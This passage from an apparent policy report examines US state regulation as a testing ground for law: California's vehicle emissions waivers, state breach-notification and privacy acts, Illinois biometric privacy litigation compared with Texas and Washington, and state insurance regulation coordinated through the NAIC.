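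The Act covers rules of general application, and the EPA had always treated a waiver as an individual decision about California. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on such questions, concluded that waivers were not rules under the Act, and the Senate parliamentarian agreed. The Senate voted to proceed anyway. President Trump signed the three resolutions on June 12, 2025.

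### Where the law stands in late 2026

California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing among other things that the administration had relabeled the waivers to get around the usual process. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025) quotes the government's reply: "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, similarly argues in *California v. United States* (2025) that courts cannot hear a claim that Congress broke the Review Act while passing legislation.

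This is probably California's harder case, because both chambers passed all three resolutions and the president signed them. At a hearing, the judge pointed out that no court had ever struck down legislation on the state's Tenth Amendment theory, according to California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*. The docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* shows that an appeals court let three groups representing carmakers or dealers join the defense in July 2026, but it shows no decision on whether the resolutions are valid. Until a court decides that question, California cannot enforce the three rules.

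In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four older waivers, including those of 2009, 2013 and 2022. California has had more success with these, because Congress had not yet voted on them. On September 2 Judge Howell issued a preliminary injunction against the EPA. She found that the agency could not classify the waivers as rules when addressing Congress while ignoring what that classification would mean elsewhere. According to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026), repealing the waivers would bar California indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions.

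The administration appealed. On November 4, senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling, but by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the waivers (Shepardson 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

The federal government has abandoned its own greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. On February 12, 2026, the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that these emissions endanger public health, which was the legal basis for the limits. Massachusetts, California and others challenged the decision in court in March, and the case was still pending on November 19, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026). The 2009 bargain let carmakers satisfy California by meeting a federal standard, but there is no longer a federal greenhouse gas standard to meet.

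### The argument over cost and uncertainty

Manufacturers complain that California's rules make them build cars that too few people want, and that the rules change too often to plan around. Bradbury (2023), in *California's Radical Effort to Transform America's Auto Industry*, also argues that one large state is using its "coercive power" to remake a national industry. Toyota, General Motors and other companies lobbied for relief before Congress acted in 2025.

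Some of the cost claims are hard to use as evidence. In opposing the 2013 waiver, a trade association of fuel makers said the zero-emission mandate would cost car buyers nationwide an amount "well exceeding $100 million." With some 15 million new vehicles sold a year, $100 million is less than $7 per vehicle. It is also the threshold for a "major rule" under the Congressional Review Act, and the association argued that the waiver was such a rule, so it probably chose the figure to meet the threshold rather than to estimate the cost. Fuel makers also lose sales when cars burn less fuel, so they had a reason to oppose the mandate even if the cars were worth their price.

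Carmakers underestimated how quickly they could control exhaust in the 1960s, but their doubts about batteries in the 1990s were sound. Regulators should therefore test industry warnings, as California's board did when it commissioned the battery panel.

The complaint about uncertainty is stronger. Carmakers need years to change their product plans, and between 2008 and 2025 the federal government refused, granted, withdrew, restored and then revoked permission for California's climate rules. But most of those reversals came from Washington. California can reply that it set long schedules, that section 202(a) already accounts for cost and lead time, and that the companies that made agreements with it in 2019 got some of the stability they wanted.

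Carmakers also object to how strict the standards are, not only to having two sets of them, and a single national rule can be just as strict as California's. In June 2026 they asked a court not to bring back the federal climate standards, which would have applied in every state. They warned that they would have to take "drastic actions" such as restricting sales of gasoline cars, according to *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards* (Guillén, 2026).

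### Why car emissions were a good subject for a state experiment

Regulators could measure the pollution with a tailpipe test, which costs little and gives a number that California, the EPA and carmakers can all check. Federal officials therefore did not have to rely on California's own assessment of its program, and disappointing results were difficult to hide.

California also had an agency, the Air Resources Board, that could use the measurements. The board tested vehicles, set technical standards and revised the standards that failed. Most states could not have done this work, but section 177 let them adopt California's standards without repeating the research behind them.

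Carmakers had to take California's rules seriously because its market was so large. A company might have stopped selling in a small state rather than design a new engine for it, but few could afford to lose their California sales.

Because the law let only California set its own emissions standards for new cars, federal regulators could learn from a second set of rules without carmakers having to meet 50. The drawback was that no other state could test its own ideas on new cars, even if they were better than California's.

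The arrangement broke down over greenhouse gases even though these advantages remained. Laboratories can measure carbon dioxide from a tailpipe as reliably as carbon monoxide, California's agency had become more expert, and more states were following it. California and the federal government had both wanted less smog and argued mainly about how quickly to reduce it. But successive presidents have disagreed about whether the federal government should limit greenhouse gas emissions at all, and better results from California would not settle that disagreement.

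## What did state data-breach and privacy laws achieve without a national law?

Congress limited the country to two sets of car emission standards but has never passed a general law on how companies handle personal data. Federal laws cover particular kinds of data, such as medical and bank records, and states can write their own rules for most of the rest.

In 2002, California became the first state to require businesses and state agencies to tell residents quickly about a data breach, in which personal information is lost or stolen, if it could lead to identity theft. The law covers a person's name combined with data such as a driver's license or credit card number. It applies based on where the customer lives, so an Oregon store that loses Californians' records has to notify them.

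Legislators hoped that people who received notice of a breach would protect themselves, for example by closing an account, and that companies would improve their security to avoid having to send one. They had no earlier law to learn from. The bill also owed a good deal to luck, and Joe Simitian, who co-introduced it, later credited "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures" and several other accidents.

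### From one state to fifty

California was the only state with a breach-notification law in force until 2005. That February the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed a breach in which criminals had obtained the records of about 163,000 people. It first notified only Californians, the only people it legally had to tell, and notified others after officials in their states objected. Eight more states had breach laws in force by the end of the year, and 19 followed in 2006. Alabama and South Dakota were the last of the fifty states to follow, in 2018.

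ChoicePoint's notices made people outside California aware that they lacked a protection Californians had, and the scandal led other states to pass similar laws. By the end of 2007, 36 states had notification laws in force, although researchers had not yet published any estimate of whether notices reduce identity theft.

### Did breach notices reduce identity theft?

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, from all 50 states in each half-year from 2002 to 2009. The FTC collects these complaints the same way in every state. Breach counts can't show what the laws achieved, because companies report more breaches once the law requires it.

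State laws took effect at different times, so the researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not. In 2006, for example, Texas had a law in force and Arizona did not. The researchers combined many such comparisons in a model that accounted for each state's usual level of identity theft, national trends, unemployment, other kinds of fraud, and laws that let people freeze their credit reports. On average, complaints fell by 6.1 percent after a state's law took effect.

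The comparison would be misleading if states had passed laws because their identity theft was unusually high. But in an earlier draft, Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more identity theft did not act sooner or faster than others. Much of the timing depended on legislative calendars.

The size of the effect is less certain. The draft estimated a reduction of 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. When the researchers modeled thefts per 100,000 people instead of the percentage change in complaints, the estimate fell to about 4 percent and the statistical evidence was weaker. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that a 2008 version, with data only up to 2007, found a reduction of about 2 percent.

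The causal claim is also questionable. The published paper describes the fall as a reduction in identity theft from breaches, but the complaints cover identity theft from every source, including stolen wallets. According to the paper, breaches caused up to 35 percent of known identity thefts, so a 6.1 percent fall in the total would require a fall of at least 17 percent in thefts from breaches. That seems a large effect for notification letters that many people ignored. Fewer than 10 percent of the people affected by the ChoicePoint breach accepted the free credit monitoring the company offered.

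Disclosure laws could have had a larger effect by pushing companies to improve their security, but the evidence that disclosure hurts companies is mixed. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no fall in Home Depot's revenue after it disclosed a breach. This result covers only one company, and fear of a scandal might still have changed how others behaved.

Even with these doubts, the study is one of the better tests of a state technology law. It also found no sign that stricter laws worked better. That finding would have been useful to anyone drafting a national law, but Congress has not passed one.

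### California's privacy act

California's broader privacy law grew out of a proposed ballot measure. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, had enough signatures to put it before voters that November. The legislature has difficulty amending laws that voters pass, so technology companies had reason to prefer an ordinary statute. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw the measure if legislators passed something similar, and they did in about a week.

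The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents find out what data a company collects about them and what it sells, have the data deleted, and tell the company to stop selling it. In 2020 voters approved a measure that added rights to correct data and to limit the use of sensitive data, such as health information. It also created the California Privacy Protection Agency to write and enforce rules. Individuals can generally sue only over data breaches.

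### How Virginia's text spread

Most states copied a different text, which began as the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington State legislators introduced in 2019 and in several later years. They never passed it, largely because they disagreed about a *private right of action*, which lets injured individuals sue instead of leaving enforcement to officials. In 2021, Virginia passed an act based on the bill but without that right.

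Of the 19 state privacy acts passed by 2024, all but California's follow this framework (Francis, *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, 2025). Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed acts in 2026 that largely follow it too (Venable, *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update*, 2026). That brings the number of states with comprehensive privacy acts to 23, or 24 counting Florida, where most of the law applies only to certain companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

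Connecticut's 2022 act shows how later states changed the Virginia text.

| | California | Virginia | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | People can limit how a company uses it | Company needs consent first | Company needs consent first |
| Automatic opt-out signals from a browser | Companies must obey them | No such duty | Companies must obey them |
| What counts as selling data | Exchange for money or anything else of value | Exchange for money only | Exchange for money or anything else of value |
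| Enforcement | Attorney general and privacy agency | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Data breaches only | None | None |

California's and Virginia's acts are each stricter on some points. Virginia requires consent before a company uses sensitive data, while California generally allows the use unless people object. But Virginia doesn't count trading data for another company's services as a sale, so a company can do this without offering an opt-out from sales. Other states have gone further on particular points. Maryland, for example, bans the sale of sensitive data. A few states, including Illinois, have separate laws on fingerprints and face scans.

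### Learning or lobbying?

*Laboratories of Capture*, by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, argues that technology companies deliberately spread a weak privacy law. It reports that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the Virginia bill and gave it to the senator who sponsored it. Amazon's political donations in Virginia rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*, based on confidential Amazon documents, also says that Amazon wrote the bill. The documents described victories over privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states.

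Legislators with few staff were especially likely to rely on help from industry. A lobbyist for a coalition that includes Amazon, Google and Meta helped develop Utah's 2022 privacy act and hoped that other states, and eventually Congress, would adopt it. In Alaska, legislators were considering a stronger bill, which went no further after a Microsoft policy director spent a whole committee meeting presenting on privacy and answering questions.

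Zeng and her coauthors wrote for Issue One, an advocacy group that wants stronger laws. Francis gives a more charitable explanation, though he also mentions lobbying as a possible cause. He says California's act was hard to copy because it kept changing through ballot measures, amendments and regulations, while the Washington bill had improved over several years. Francis works for the Future of Privacy Forum, which Amazon and other technology companies fund. One of the forum's experts answered technical questions for Virginia's senators while they considered the bill.

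States added protections to what lobbyists gave them. Colorado and Connecticut borrowed California's broader definition of a sale and its opt-out signals. Utah originally left out the right to correct data and added it in 2025. Even the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that considers Connecticut's act far too weak, based its own proposed bill on that act. EPIC explains in *The State Data Privacy Act* that many lawmakers had told it they would rather strengthen an existing law than start again.

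Party affiliation does not explain the spread either. Democratic and Republican states have both adopted versions of the text, and Alabama's legislature passed its act 104–0 in the House and 34–0 in the Senate, according to DLA Piper (2026).

But legislators had no good results to copy yet. When Virginia's act took effect in January 2023, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut had already passed theirs, and seven more states had done so by September 2023, according to *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024). At most, these states learned which wording other legislatures and companies would accept. Lobbying better explains why they started from Virginia's text, and their own judgment probably accounts for many of the later additions.

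### Did companies comply, and did people use their rights?

The most detailed evidence concerns data brokers, companies that sell information about people who are not their customers. California's 2023 Delete Act requires them to register with the state and publish how many privacy requests they receive. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) checked all 522 registered brokers after the July 2025 reporting deadline and found that only 9 percent had published every required figure, while 45 percent had published none.

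They then examined how 250 of the brokers handled requests. Weighting the sample to represent all 522, they estimated that 43 percent gave people no way to use all six of their rights. About 37 percent demanded proof of identity for requests where the law forbids it. One opt-out form required users to solve eight puzzles in a row to prove they were human.

People used some rights far more than others. Brokers that published figures for 2024 received an average of about 429,000 requests to stop selling data and 40,000 to delete it, but only 377 to see what they had collected. A few brokers with very high totals raise these averages. The median broker received 3,268 requests of all kinds, and the highest total was 29.6 million.

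These numbers do not measure how many people used their rights, because some services send requests to many brokers on one person's behalf and companies may include requests from outside California. But people probably use a right more when one action covers many companies. Brokers listed in an industry tool that sends opt-outs to 97 companies at once received 58 percent more opt-out requests than other brokers, though they may also have been better known.

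California's Delete Act created a state website where residents can ask every registered data broker to delete their data, and brokers must honor those requests from August 2026. A browser opt-out signal similarly saves people from filling in a form on every website.

Nobody has shown that people in California are better protected than people in Virginia or in a state with no privacy act. The broker study found that companies often ignore California's rules, but it measured compliance only in that state, and there is no count of privacy harms comparable to the FTC's count of identity theft complaints. Researchers could make some comparisons if more states required companies to publish their request numbers in the same form.

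### Why the federal bills failed

Congress came closest to passing a national privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53–2. The bill was a compromise that would have preempted most state privacy laws, as Republicans wanted, and given individuals a limited right to sue, as Democrats wanted.

Both votes against the bill came from California Democrats. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, then declined to endorse it, noting state leaders' objections that it did not guarantee the same protections as California's law. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. The full House never voted on it.

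In 2024 Cantwell and the Republican chair of the House committee tried a similar compromise, the American Privacy Rights Act. The House committee canceled its vote on the bill that June. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the obstacle was the private right of action.

House Republicans' 2026 bill, the SECURE Data Act, drops the compromise. It would override state laws related to its provisions. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, and individuals could not sue under it. People could have their data corrected or deleted and opt out of its sale, and companies would need consent to use sensitive data. These provisions closely resemble the Virginia text, and supporters describe the bill as an extension of the state laws, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*.

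At a hearing on June 3, the subcommittee's chair, Gus Bilirakis, argued that the state laws confuse businesses and leave people in other states unprotected. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full committee, answered that the bill would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and Californians' ability to send one request to all data brokers. He said it would also override state breach notification laws, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

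Later that month, House leaders announced an agreement on a children's internet safety bill that includes privacy and data broker provisions, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive privacy law, and pending bills will expire when its term ends in January.

### Do differing state laws force Congress to act?

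People on both sides of the privacy debate have expected state laws to produce a federal one. In 2021 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Emerging Patchwork or Laboratories of Democracy?* predicted that pressure on Congress would keep increasing as more states offered models. Since then the number of state acts has grown from 2 to more than 20, but Congress has considered several major bills without passing one. Congress has not passed a general breach-notification law either, even though all fifty states have had their own since 2018.

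State laws give companies a reason to want a national rule, but that rule could weaken protections residents already have. Pelosi in 2022 and Pallone in 2026 both objected because of protections that states had already passed. Congress could avoid this problem by setting a federal floor, which would let California and Maryland keep their stricter rules, but companies would still face the differences between states that they want removed.

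The spread of the Virginia text may also have made companies more willing to accept Congress's inaction. If most state laws have the same structure and don't let individuals sue, a company may prefer them to a federal law that does. Carmakers in the 1960s feared that states would write incompatible standards, and Congress stepped in before that happened, whereas companies helped write the state privacy laws.

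## What did three different biometric laws show about enforcement?

Most state privacy acts leave enforcement to officials, so they give little evidence of what happens when individuals can sue. State laws on biometric data allow a better comparison. Biometric data are measurements of the body that identify a person, such as a fingerprint or the geometry of a face. In 2008, Illinois passed a law on companies' use of such data. Texas's current statute took effect in 2009, and Washington passed its law in 2017.

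Illinois passed its law while companies were testing fingerprint payment at Chicago grocery stores and gas stations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) notes in its findings that people can replace a compromised Social Security number but not a fingerprint.

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must do first | Explain in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep them, and get a written release | Inform the person and get consent | Give notice, get consent or offer a way to prevent later commercial use |
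| Who can enforce the law | Anyone whose rights a company violates | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| What a violation can cost | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless, or actual losses if greater | Up to $25,000 | Penalties under the state consumer protection act |

Illinois and Texas cover the same kinds of data, and under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* a company also needs consent before it captures them for a commercial purpose. The main difference is who can enforce the rule. The Washington State Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers* (2017) is much narrower. It excludes data taken from photographs and defines a commercial purpose as selling or sharing the data for unrelated marketing, so it does not cover an employer's fingerprint time clock. Washington is a poor test of official enforcement because most of the conduct that led to lawsuits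 in Illinois would be legal there.

The fixed sums in the Illinois law are called statutory damages. People whose fingerprints a company scanned without permission usually can't show that they lost money, so without a fixed sum they would have little to sue for. The company also has to pay the legal fees of anyone who wins. Because one lawsuit can combine the claims of thousands of people, damages of $1,000 each can add up to millions of dollars.

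### From a thumbprint to a flood of lawsuits

The Illinois law still went largely unused until 2015, according to *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025). The law lets a person "aggrieved" by a violation sue, and one obstacle was companies' argument that this required harm beyond the violation itself.

The case that settled the question began in 2014, when 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach visited a Six Flags amusement park on a school trip. The park scanned his thumb for a season pass without giving the family written notice or asking for a release. He never went back, but the company kept the print. His mother sued on his behalf without alleging that anyone had misused the print.

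In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a plaintiff did not have to show actual damage to sue under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The Act lets an "aggrieved" person sue, and the court reasoned that Illinois courts had for more than a century understood that term to include anyone whose legal rights were violated. The court added that when the legislature wanted to require actual damage, as in the state's consumer fraud law, it had said so.

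Fensom and colleagues counted 12 lawsuits in federal court in 2018 and 173 in 2020. Workers brought 58 percent of the 909 federal cases from 2015 to 2024 that the study examined, mostly over fingerprints. Unlike customers, who can often decline a face scan, workers who have to clock in may have no choice. The law offers them little help, since it lets an employer make signing the release a condition of the job.

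Latrina Cothron, a manager at the restaurant chain White Castle, scanned her fingerprint to see pay stubs and use the company's computers. White Castle argued that any claim arose at the first scan, which would have made her lawsuit too late. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that a new claim arises with every scan or transmission.

This meant that companies might owe damages for every scan too. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to 9,500 current and former employees, or about $1.8 million each. Dissenting justices warned of "extraordinary damages", the National Law Review reported. The majority replied that courts appeared to have discretion over the amount and that nothing in the law suggested legislators intended to destroy businesses. It asked the legislature to clarify how to calculate damages.

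### What the 2024 amendment changed

The legislature responded within a year and a half with an amendment that took effect on August 2, 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method now owes that person at most one award. The same limit applies to repeated disclosure to one recipient. The amendment also lets companies obtain the release by electronic signature.

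Suppose a warehouse has 100 workers who scan a fingerprint when they arrive and leave, but it never asks them to sign a release. Over three years of 250 working days each, every worker makes 1,500 scans, for a total of 150,000, all within the five-year limit for suing. If courts awarded damages for each scan, the warehouse would owe $150 million for negligence or $750 million for recklessness. After the amendment, it would owe at most $100,000 or $500,000. Those sums would double if it had also sent the fingerprints to a payroll company without consent, because disclosure is a separate violation.

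The old figures were the most a court could have awarded, and no court is known to have ordered anything close to them. In 2022 the first jury to decide a case under the law found that the railroad BNSF had taken fingerprints from 45,600 truck drivers without proper consent. It awarded $5,000 per driver, or $228 million. A judge set the award aside because damages were discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million. The jury counted each driver only once, so the amendment would not have reduced the original award.

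The legislature did not say whether the new limit applied to lawsuits already filed. Most federal trial judges who considered the question decided that it did not. In November 2024 Judge Elaine Bucklo ruled that it did, but she reversed that decision four months later. In April 2026 a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, restored her first result in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. The court noted that the legislature had changed the section on damages but not the section on companies' duties. Illinois courts treat a change in remedies as procedural, so it applies to pending cases.

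This ruling does not bind Illinois's own courts, and the state supreme court had not addressed the question when the Seventh Circuit ruled, as the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2026) explains. The ruling may also send some cases back to state courts, because federal courts generally hear disputes between parties from different states only when more than $75,000 is at stake. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged about 1,500 scans, worth up to $7.5 million, but his claim is now worth at most $5,000.

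New filings fell from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, according to figures from the law firm Duane Morris in TMA News' *Illinois' Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*. The amendment probably explains much of the fall, since it made most employment cases worth far less. But more employers had probably also started asking for releases after years of publicity.

The limit protects a company with millions of customers much less. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that a class action over face scans of photos on iPhones was still going ahead in August 2026, after Apple failed to get an appeals court to review the decision to let it proceed as a group claim. The case is worth up to $32.5 billion, which would be $5,000 each for 6.5 million people. Apple may still win. An Illinois appeals court has ruled in another case that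 Apple did not possess face and fingerprint data that stayed on users' own devices, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *2023 Case Report* (2023).

### Facebook in two states

Facebook used to scan faces in uploaded photos and suggest whom to tag. Because it did this in both Illinois and Texas, its record gives the closest comparison between private and official enforcement.

Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015, and a judge approved a $650 million settlement in 2021. That November, Facebook announced it would shut the system down and delete the face data of more than a billion people worldwide. Texas's attorney general did not sue until February 2022, in the first lawsuit under a statute that had been in force for almost 13 years. Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion.

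Texas therefore obtained more money, but only after Facebook had announced that it would end the practice. The Texas settlement went to the state, while the Illinois settlement paid users and their lawyers. The Illinois lawsuit was probably one reason Facebook gave up the system, though the company also faced pressure from federal regulators and public criticism. The lawsuit probably also helped Texas by showing that a similar claim could succeed.

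Illinois users also settled with Google first, for $100 million in 2022 over its photo service. Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion in 2025, but that agreement also covered location tracking and private browsing, so it is unclear how much of the money was for the biometric claims.

These cases show that an attorney general with the power to seek large penalties can win a lot of money from a rich company, but they leave open whether one would pursue thousands of ordinary employers, as private lawyers did in Illinois. A private right of action does not guarantee early enforcement either, since the Illinois law went largely unused for its first seven years.

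Clearview AI, a start-up, collected billions of photos from the internet to build a face-recognition database that it sold to police. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued it under the Illinois law. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to the database to most private companies nationwide, and to Illinois police for five years. A separate class action sought money, but Clearview could not afford large damages. In 2025 a judge instead approved a settlement that gave the class 23 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million. This gave people who objected to Clearview's business a financial interest in its success.

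### Effective enforcement or a business for lawyers?

Supporters of private lawsuits can argue that the Illinois law was easy to obey. An employer with a fingerprint clock had to give workers a brief notice, get a signed form from them and publish a policy on when it would delete the data. Many employers had done none of this until lawyers started suing, and no attorney general has enough staff to check every time clock in a state.

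Opponents argue that the lawsuits mostly punished missing paperwork. *Who Benefits from BIPA*, a study by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, found that 88 percent of lawsuits were disputes over employee timekeeping. That share exceeds the 58 percent of federal cases that workers brought, partly because the study also covered state courts. The study counted 296 federal and 381 state filings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Most Illinois Biometric Privacy Suits Hit Employers, Study Finds* (2023).

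The industry group also reports that in eight settlements involving consumers, law firms received an average of $11.5 million each per case, while individuals received $506. This comparison is misleading because one firm can represent millions of people, so the lawyers' share of the settlement is a better measure. In the Facebook case, lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15 percent of the settlement, and most of the money went to users.

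A stronger objection is that the possible damages had little connection to harm. Before the amendment, an employer that forgot the form for three years might have owed hundreds of times more than one that forgot it for a day, even if nobody had misused a fingerprint. The prospect of such a sum also pressures a company to settle a weak claim. But limiting damages to one award per person creates a different problem, which the plaintiffs in *Clay* raised. A company that has already broken the law owes the same people no more in damages if it keeps scanning them, though a court can still order it to stop.

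Some companies avoided the risk by withdrawing products. Google's Nest cameras can learn to recognize familiar faces, but the company does not offer the feature in Illinois, according to WJBC, a local radio station. Illinois residents lose a convenience, and their visitors avoid face scans they never agreed to. Whether this is a drawback of the law or a success depends on how much weight one gives to convenience and to visitors' privacy.

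The private right of action led to more enforcement. We don't know whether it made people safer, because the studies count lawsuits and settlements rather than cases of stolen or misused biometric data. Researchers could at least compare compliance by asking employers with fingerprint time clocks in Illinois and Texas for their consent forms and deletion policies. That would show whether the threat of private lawsuits changed how companies ordinarily handle this data, including companies that nobody sued.

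### What other states did with the evidence

Most states that now require consent for biometric data have left out the private right of action. Washington's 2017 law does not mention face geometry, and the law firm Hunton suggests in *Washington Becomes Third State to Enact Biometric Privacy Law* that legislators may have omitted it in response to lawsuits in Illinois. A Texas bill would have let affected individuals sue for the $25,000 penalty, but the statute still leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

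Business groups warned legislators about the Illinois law. In April 2024, while Vermont's Senate was considering a privacy bill, a life insurers' association gave senators a 2021 paper from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform. *A Bad Match* says the Illinois law has produced more "litigation abuse" than consumer protection. Vermont's legislature passed the bill with a limited right to sue, and the governor vetoed it, partly because of that right.

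This is policy learning in a limited sense, since officials used another state's experience to decide against a rule. But most of the evidence came from opponents of the law, who knew its costs well and had little reason to investigate its benefits. The long dispute over Washington State's general privacy bill also suggests that many legislators would have resisted private lawsuits even if they had never heard about Illinois.

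Washington later took a middle course with its 2023 health data law, which covers biometric data. People can sue under the state's consumer protection act, but they must show an injury to their business or property, and the act sets no minimum award. A case like Alexander Rosenbach's would probably fail under this law.

Texas has revised its rules without changing who enforces them. Since January 2026, a photo's presence on the internet has not counted as consent to capture biometric data from it, unless the person in the photo posted it. This change addresses the kind of collection Clearview practiced. The same amendment exempts the use of biometric data to train AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a particular person.

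Illinois made the clearest correction based on experience. After its courts exposed a problem with the damages, its legislature limited them but kept the right to sue. *A Bad Match* and the Chamber of Progress study both predate that change, so a legislature that relies on them today is judging the old version of the law.

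## How has insurance stayed under state regulation, and at what price?

Congress decided in 1945 to leave insurance regulation with the states, whereas privacy stayed with them because Congress could not agree on a general law. States license insurers and the agents who sell policies, review the wording and price of many policies, and check that companies can pay claims. They have kept this role partly by coordinating their rules, often when Congress was threatening to take over.

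### How Congress left insurance to the states

After the Civil War, Virginia required out-of-state insurers to get a license and deposit bonds with the state treasurer. Samuel Paul, an agent for several New York fire insurers, sold policies there without the deposit, and a court fined him $50. Paul argued, with the industry's backing, that the law interfered with commerce between the states. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the Supreme Court ruled that "issuing a policy of insurance is not a transaction of commerce", which left insurance regulation to the states for the next 75 years.

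By the 1940s insurers had come to like this arrangement. When the Justice Department prosecuted the South-Eastern Underwriters Association, a group of nearly 200 fire insurers, for fixing prices, the insurers argued that federal antitrust law could not apply to them. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against them, holding that insurance was interstate commerce. The decision also cast doubt on state insurance taxes and price rules, so state officials joined the industry in asking Congress for help.

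Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which reverses the usual order of preemption by letting a state insurance law prevail over a conflicting federal law, unless the federal law specifically concerns insurance. The act also exempts insurers from most federal antitrust law where states regulate them. In 1946 the Supreme Court held that the act freed states from the dormant Commerce Clause too, and let South Carolina keep a tax that fell only on out-of-state insurers. States therefore have more freedom over insurance than over almost any other national industry, though Congress can take that freedom back at any time.

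### Coordination without a national regulator

State insurance commissioners formed what is now the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) in 1871. Its members are the heads of the insurance departments of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The association drafts *model laws*, which are texts for states to enact in similar form, and keeps databases for all the departments, but it has no power to regulate. Its committees often take months or years to agree, according to *Insurance Reciprocity And Uniformity* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

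Insurers file financial statements in a common format, so a regulator in Ohio can examine a company based in Connecticut. Since the 1990s, states have also used a shared formula called risk-based capital. It sets a minimum amount of capital for each insurer, which rises with the riskiness of the insurer's investments and policies. An insurer with $120 million in capital and a minimum of $50 million has a ratio of 240 percent. If it moves into riskier investments and its minimum rises to $75 million, the ratio falls to 160 percent. An insurer whose ratio is below 200 percent has to give its regulator a recovery plan. The regulator may take control of the company if the ratio is below 100 percent and must do so if it is below 70 percent.

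A formula only helps if each state enforces it. Several large insurers failed in the 1980s, and congressional investigators blamed weak state supervision. In 1990 the NAIC began accrediting state insurance departments, periodically reviewing whether each has the legal powers and staff to supervise insurers' finances. States generally rely on an accredited department's examination of an insurer instead of repeating it. If a state loses accreditation, its insurers may face extra examinations by other states, so they have a reason to lobby for the laws that accreditation requires. All 50 states eventually became accredited.

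The association has been much less successful when states lose nothing by refusing.

| Common effort | What a refusal could lead to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation for financial supervision, 1990 | Extra examinations of the state's insurers | All 50 states |
| Shared recognition of agents' licenses, 2000 | Federal takeover if too few states joined | 35 states by 2002, 47 states and other jurisdictions by 2009 |
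| Model law on examining how insurers treat customers, 2004 | Nothing | One state by 2009 |
| Joint approval of life insurance products, 2006 | Nothing | 34 states by 2009, without California, Florida or New York |

States may also have agreed more readily on financial supervision because they all need it, since an insurer that fails can leave unpaid claims in every state where it sold policies. But NAIC officials told GAO that other states rejected the 2004 model law because it would have limited how they regulated their own markets. This suggests that states will not give up control without a reason.

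### The threat over agents' licenses

An insurance agent in the 1990s who wanted to sell policies in 20 states had to satisfy 20 sets of licensing requirements. In November 1999, Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a broader law on banks and other financial companies, which gave the states until November 12, 2002 to fix this. At least 29 states and territories, a majority, had to adopt either uniform licensing laws or reciprocity, meaning they would accept one another's licensing decisions. Otherwise, a new national body would take over licensing agents who worked across state lines.

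The NAIC chose reciprocity as the easier option and wrote a model law that let an agent licensed in their home state get a license in another by sending an application, proof of good standing and a fee. By June 2001, 35 legislatures had passed laws meant to comply, according to Insurance Journal's *NARAB Requirement for Licensing Reciprocity Surpassed* (2001). In August 2002, three months before the deadline, the NAIC certified 35 states as reciprocal.

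This is unusually clear evidence that a federal threat can get states to act. Commissioners had complained about inconsistent licensing for years, and most legislatures acted within two years of the threat. However, the law measured compliance by the number of states that acted, regardless of how many customers they had. According to PropertyCasualty360's *CIAB* (2002), the head of a national brokers' group complained that four of the largest states had not done enough. In 2009, California, Florida, New York and Washington were still uncertified.

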